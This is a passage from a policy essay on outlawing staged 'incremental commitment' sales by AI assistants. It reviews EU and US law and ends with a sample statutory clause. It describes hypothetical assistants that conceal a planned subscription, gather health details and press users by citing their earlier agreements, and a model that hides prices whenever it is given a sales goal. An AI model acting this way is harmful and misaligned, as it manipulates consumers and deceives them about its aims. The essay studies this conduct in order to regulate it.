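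That threshold suits a prohibition with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also means the article does not cover most staged sales. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that the Act otherwise imposes minimal obligations on chatbots and customer-service assistants.

### What ChatGPT's designation changes

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban has no harm threshold. The article gives three examples of practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: making one choice more prominent than others, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join.

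The Commission's designation of ChatGPT in August 2026 did not bring it under Article 25, which applies to online platforms. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine to bring it within the Act's stricter regime. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, and private conversations are not disseminated to the public. A feature that published users' own chatbots for anyone to try might qualify as a platform, but Article 25 would then cover only that feature.

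Even a platform could not breach Article 25 through an ordinary sale to a consumer, because the article excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data-protection law already covers. Those laws are the most likely to apply when an assistant sells a subscription or collects health details.

The designation does require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' mental well-being and fundamental rights, which under the Act include consumer protection. OpenAI could therefore examine whether ChatGPT uses early agreements to win later ones, and if it didn't, regulators could ask why. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to PPC Land (2026). These duties don't apply to the recipe company, because its app is far below the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

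### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would fill part of this gap. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. According to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the old framework came from a market that predated the attention economy and subscription-based digital services. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

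Article 10 is the most relevant provision. It borrows its wording from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but covers every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would bar traders from designing or operating an interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would cover the recipe company whatever its size, and a regulator would not have to show significant harm. The company would argue that each message was accurate and its final offer was clear, so the outcome would depend on how courts interpret "manipulate".

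Another change would help a regulator act on the early steps. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A misleading omission could therefore matter on day 2, when the man kept using the app and described his family's illnesses, as well as on day 18, when he paid.

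The proposal also blacklists ten dark patterns, which would be illegal whatever their effect. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) and *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš), they include false claims that stock is running out, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. None of these fits the meal plan. The man never refused anything, and nobody told him that refusing would be a mistake. A new rule on free trials would not help him either. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), a trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted, but the man's trial was due to lapse and he accepted.

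The Commission could add patterns to the digital part of the blacklist without passing a new law. Incremental commitment would be a candidate if someone could define it narrowly enough to exclude tutors.

Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those meeting criteria such as a maximum price, or none. She could change the setting at any time. If the provider was paid for proposing a contract, or had a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever her setting.

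These rules cover a retailer's own shopping assistant, so they might cover the recipe company's assistant if it could set up the subscription itself. Dolejš reports that an agent must give basic information, including the price and the trader's identity, before asking for consent. The man received that information on day 18, just before he agreed. Article 26 therefore protects him when he enters the contract but not during the previous seventeen days.

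Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including engagement streaks and some AI interactions, and mainly requires companies to let users switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, worries that companies will use the switch to defend manipulation. She also reports that the Commission decided against turning these features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. A switch would be almost useless against incremental commitment, because users can't turn off a sales sequence they don't know they are in.

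Any breach of the new digital rules would count as unfair in itself, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. The technology trade association CCIA has already objected that the act overlaps with existing law (*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, 2026). Some of the overlap seems useful, though, because the exclusions in Article 25 leave a recipe company's interface outside the existing platform rules.

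### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have mostly legislated about companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, after reports of harm to teenagers and suicidal users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier version of the bill also restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways to increase engagement, but legislators removed that part before passing it.

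New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires similar crisis procedures and regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person. Both states exclude bots that businesses use only for customer service. A recipe assistant that stuck to recipes and sales would probably fall outside both laws, and neither would require it to disclose a future offer.

Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, goes further for minors. It requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". Its examples include pretending to be lonely when a minor wants to end a conversation, and asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them. Hiniker and colleagues describe chatbots that plead with users for care, and note that apps could profit by selling virtual gifts for the chatbot. The Washington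 list addresses that combination of affection and sales, but it would not cover an assistant that never pretended to have feelings.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. It also barred them from making dependence a design goal or obstructing users who wanted to leave. The wording about unreasonable decisions is broad enough to cover a staged sale. But the draft applied to services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, so it would not easily fit a plain recipe assistant. An official would also have to decide which decisions are unreasonable, a more paternalistic judgment than whether the company disclosed its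 price.

Drafters can usefully borrow the companion laws' technique of listing concrete behaviours, but the laws' scope is a poor model because an assistant can steer users who feel no affection for it. The meal-plan assistant needed only a memory and an undisclosed aim to steer the man.

### Using existing law against AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already investigating AI companies under its existing general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. Later that month, Axios reported, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its document requests reportedly concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, so there is no sign yet that it is examining staged sales. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that a company broke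 the law.

The power to demand evidence would matter in a case about incremental commitment, because outsiders seldom see an assistant's instructions or the outcomes its training rewarded.

State attorneys general can bring their own cases. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects that, whether or not Florida wins, other plaintiffs will use the suit as a model and lawmakers will learn from it about problems they may want to prohibit.

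Florida's consumer statute bans unconscionable, unfair and deceptive practices in trade. A complaint about the meal plan under such a statute could plead the same facts as both deception, because the assistant gave an incomplete reason for its health questions, and unfairness, because customers could not see where the sequence led. Both claims would have much the same gaps as under federal law. If a statute were written for the tactic, the state would not have to fit the case into either category.

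### Four ways to draft a ban

A drafter can prohibit a technique, an effect or a failure to follow a process, or can impose a duty of loyalty to the user.

| Approach | What the regulator must prove | Who bears the burden | Likely evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technique | The assistant did what the statute describes | The regulator | Rewording the message, or inventing a technique that is not on the list |
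| Effect | The sequence changed decisions and, in some laws, caused harm | The regulator, unless the law makes companies test | Avoiding experiments that would reveal the effect |
| Process | The assistant omitted a notice, a request for consent or a way to cancel | The regulator, using records the company must keep | Burying the notice, or asking so often that people stop reading |
| Duty of loyalty | The company had a conflict and put its own interest first | The company could have to justify itself once the regulator shows a conflict | Describing the assistant as a salesperson instead of an adviser |

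Banning a specific technique gives companies the clearest warning. A legislature could forbid an assistant to cite a customer's earlier agreement as a reason to buy, and an auditor could find violations by reading transcripts. But the rule would miss the classic foot-in-the-door technique, in which nobody mentions the earlier agreement, and a language model can reword a forbidden sentence in many ways. The Commission's proposed power to extend its blacklist would help, although updating a list still takes longer than changing an assistant's instructions. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices, so that the law does not depend on the technology a seller uses.

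A ban on effects covers any wording, including techniques nobody has named yet. It is also the most expensive to enforce, because a regulator would often need hundreds of people per group and the company's help to assign them at random. A law could require deployers above a certain size to run the upfront comparison themselves and hand over the results. Even then, the regulator would have to separate the effect of earlier agreements from the effect of what customers had learned about the dinners.

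Process rules avoid that problem because they do not depend on why people bought. The regulator checks when the price first appeared, whether the user agreed separately to the larger commitment, and how many steps it took to cancel. But companies can follow the letter of such rules while defeating their purpose. Domínguez de Olazábal points to cookie banners, where companies made a sound consent requirement difficult for users to get through, then cited users' frustration as a reason to weaken the law. A process rule should therefore require only a few notices, each shown while the user still has a real choice.

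The fourth approach would make the assistant's provider put the user's interests ahead of its own, as a lawyer must with a client. Similarly, US Senator Mark Warner wants autonomous agents to operate like fiduciaries, and wants a federal registry of trusted ones, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The law firm William Fry, writing for Legal 500, describes the conflict rule in Article 26 as a duty of loyalty, because an agent that earns commissions must stop and ask for confirmation in cases where an agent without that conflict may proceed. The rule is weaker than a fiduciary's duty because it requires disclosure and confirmation but doesn't require the agent to recommend the best option. In the sponsored-book experiment described earlier, warnings and labels made little difference to how many people followed the chatbot's recommendation.

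A duty of loyalty suits some assistants better than others. An agent that a consumer instructs to find the cheapest flight acts for that consumer. If its provider receives a share of each sale, the provider has a reason to use the usual sales tricks, and CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives the example of a false countdown beside a request to authorise a purchase. The recipe company's assistant is more like a shop employee, whom nobody expects to recommend a competitor, and the company would say that it never promised loyalty. A drafter could meet that objection by limiting the duty to information that users give in confidence. For example, the law could bar an assistant that asks users about their blood pressure, as a dietitian would, from using the answer to sell to them unless they had agreed to that use.

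Some European proposals would raise the standard of care that every trader owes, without imposing a duty of loyalty. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, recommends making fairness by design and by default part of traders' "professional diligence". In a brief published by the DSA Observatory, researchers propose a "digital professional diligence" standard that a trader would breach by exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability. Both standards would give courts flexibility, but a company designing a sales assistant would have to guess what they required.

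Process rules are the best foundation for prohibiting incremental commitment, because the tactic's most distinctive feature is its undisclosed target, and a dated record can show when that target was disclosed. A short rule on technique can deal with pressure after disclosure. The size of the penalty can then depend on evidence of effects, and a duty of loyalty can apply separately to agents that act for the user.

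### A sample clause

The following draft uses that combination. It is meant for civil enforcement and would sit alongside existing bans on deception.

> (1) This section applies when a business uses an AI assistant to seek a covered commitment from a consumer, meaning a payment, a contract, or permission to share financial, health or similarly sensitive information with somebody else. (2) Before the assistant makes the first request that the business knows or should know will help to win a covered commitment, the assistant must tell the consumer, in a separate message, what commitment it will seek, when it expects to do so, and the total price and other main terms. If the commitment becomes foreseeable only later, the assistant must give the notice then. (3) The assistant must ask for each covered commitment separately. It must not present the consumer's earlier agreement, answer or effort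 as a reason to accept, unless the consumer has asked for such reminders for that purpose. It may report facts that help the consumer judge the offer. (4) When the consumer accepts, the business must send the consumer a dated list of the requests that led to the commitment. For 14 days the consumer may cancel in no more steps than it took to accept. If the consumer cancels, the business must refund any payments and stop any sharing of data. (5) The business must keep the assistant's instructions and a dated record of its requests for two years. If consumers who came for different purposes regularly received the same request for a covered commitment, or if the business cannot produce these records, a court must presume that the business was pursuing that commitment from the assistant's first request. The business may rebut the presumption.

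In the original meal-plan case, the company breaks paragraph 2 on day 1. It had instructed the assistant to lead people to the yearly plan, so it knew that the free week would help sell that plan. The assistant should have sent a message saying that it would offer a $119 yearly plan when the trial ended. A notice listing twelve products would not comply, because it would not tell the man which commitment the assistant would seek.

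On day 18, the assistant breaks paragraph 3 when it reminds the man that he wanted to avoid what had happened to his father. It is still allowed to tell him that he cooked 11 of the 18 dinners, which helps him judge the offer. Even without the reminder, the company would have broken paragraph 2.

The clause also covers the careful company from the previous section, which discloses its price on day 1 and later reminds the man that he always finishes what he starts. Disclosing the price satisfies paragraph 2, but the reminder breaks paragraph 3. If the company had trained its assistant only on sales, without writing down a plan, paragraph 5 would apply. People who asked about allergies, leftovers and cheap dinners would all have received the same $119 offer, and the company would have to explain why this did not mean it was pursuing that sale from the start.

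The clause does not cover the maths tutor, because a pupil who agrees to an easy problem on Monday and a page of quadratic equations on Friday has not paid, signed a contract or shared sensitive information. The tutor may start with easy problems, raise the difficulty and remind her how far she has come.

The answer changes if the tutoring company sells a $200 exam course and instructs the assistant to recommend it after three free lessons. The assistant must then mention the course and its price before the first lesson, which takes one message. After the third lesson, it may tell the pupil that she solved six of ten exam questions and which topics she missed, but it may not tell her that stopping now would waste her work.

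If the company gives no such instruction and the pupil asks in the third week how to prepare for an exam, the course becomes foreseeable at that point. The assistant can describe the course and give its price in that reply, as long as any question designed to help sell the course comes in a later message. A company whose tutor mentions the course only to pupils who ask about exams could also easily rebut the presumption in paragraph 5.

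### Objections to the clause

A company could tell what the sample clause forbids more easily than what the AI Act forbids, because most of the clause depends on dates, messages and numbers of steps. Under the AI Act, a business has to predict whether a court will find that it "appreciably" impaired a decision and caused "significant" harm. The clause would still leave a company unsure what it "should know" will help to win a commitment, and which facts "help the consumer judge the offer". A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing worked examples and a standard notice, and by treating companies that use the notice as complying with paragraph 2.

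In the United States, free speech is a more serious obstacle. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a companion chatbot's output was speech. But a company's sales messages are probably commercial speech even when a chatbot writes them, so a drafter should assume they have some protection.

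Paragraph 2 should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court held that governments may require a business to give factual, uncontroversial information about its own offer if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and is not unduly burdensome. A price notice resembles the card that the FTC required Britannica's salesmen to show at the door, a requirement that a federal appeals court upheld.

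Paragraph 3 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it forbids statements that may be true. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government would have to show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The evidence for this is thin. In Yang's investment experiment, for example, quoting people's own reasons back to them had no detectable effect beyond that of questioning their decision, though the experiment was too small to rule out a large one. A legislature that wants paragraph 3 should first commission a larger test with real purchases. It should also make the paragraphs severable, so that the duty to disclose survives if a court strikes down the limit on reminders.

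The clause would also prevent some purchases that people would have enjoyed. In the invented sleep-company example, a rule that pushed the company all the way to an upfront offer would prevent 7.2 regretted purchases per 100 people, but also 1.8 welcome ones. That looks like a good trade-off, but real figures could differ. An announced sequence might preserve more of the welcome purchases because people could still try the product first. A legislature could require a trial of the notice before applying it everywhere.

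The prohibition would still allow useful suggestions, because an assistant may mention any product and explain why it might suit the user. Paragraph 1 leaves out small non-financial requests so that users don't get too many notices. A legislature could also exempt payments below, say, $10, as long as it adds up repeated charges so that a company can't avoid the rule by splitting $119 into twelve payments.

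A recipe company may say that it only bought access to a model, while the model's developer says that it never wrote a sales instruction. British regulators have rejected the first excuse. According to Black, the Competition and Markets Authority made clear in guidance published on 9 March 2026 that consumer law applies to conduct by AI agents as it does to other conduct. The law firm TLT summarises the point as "delegating decisions to software does not delegate legal accountability", and notes that the authority can fine companies up to 10% of global turnover.

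The sample clause likewise puts the duty on the business that deploys the assistant, because that business sets the price, writes the instructions and can keep the records. But a small company may not be able to discover that a model hides prices whenever it is given a sales goal. The developer can test for that behaviour once for thousands of customers. A companion provision should require developers to run staged-sales tests, tell deployers the results and supply the logging required by paragraph 5. A developer that knew its model hid prices and didn't tell the deployer should share liability. If the developer had warned the recipe company and the company had switched off the safeguard, the company alone should be liable.
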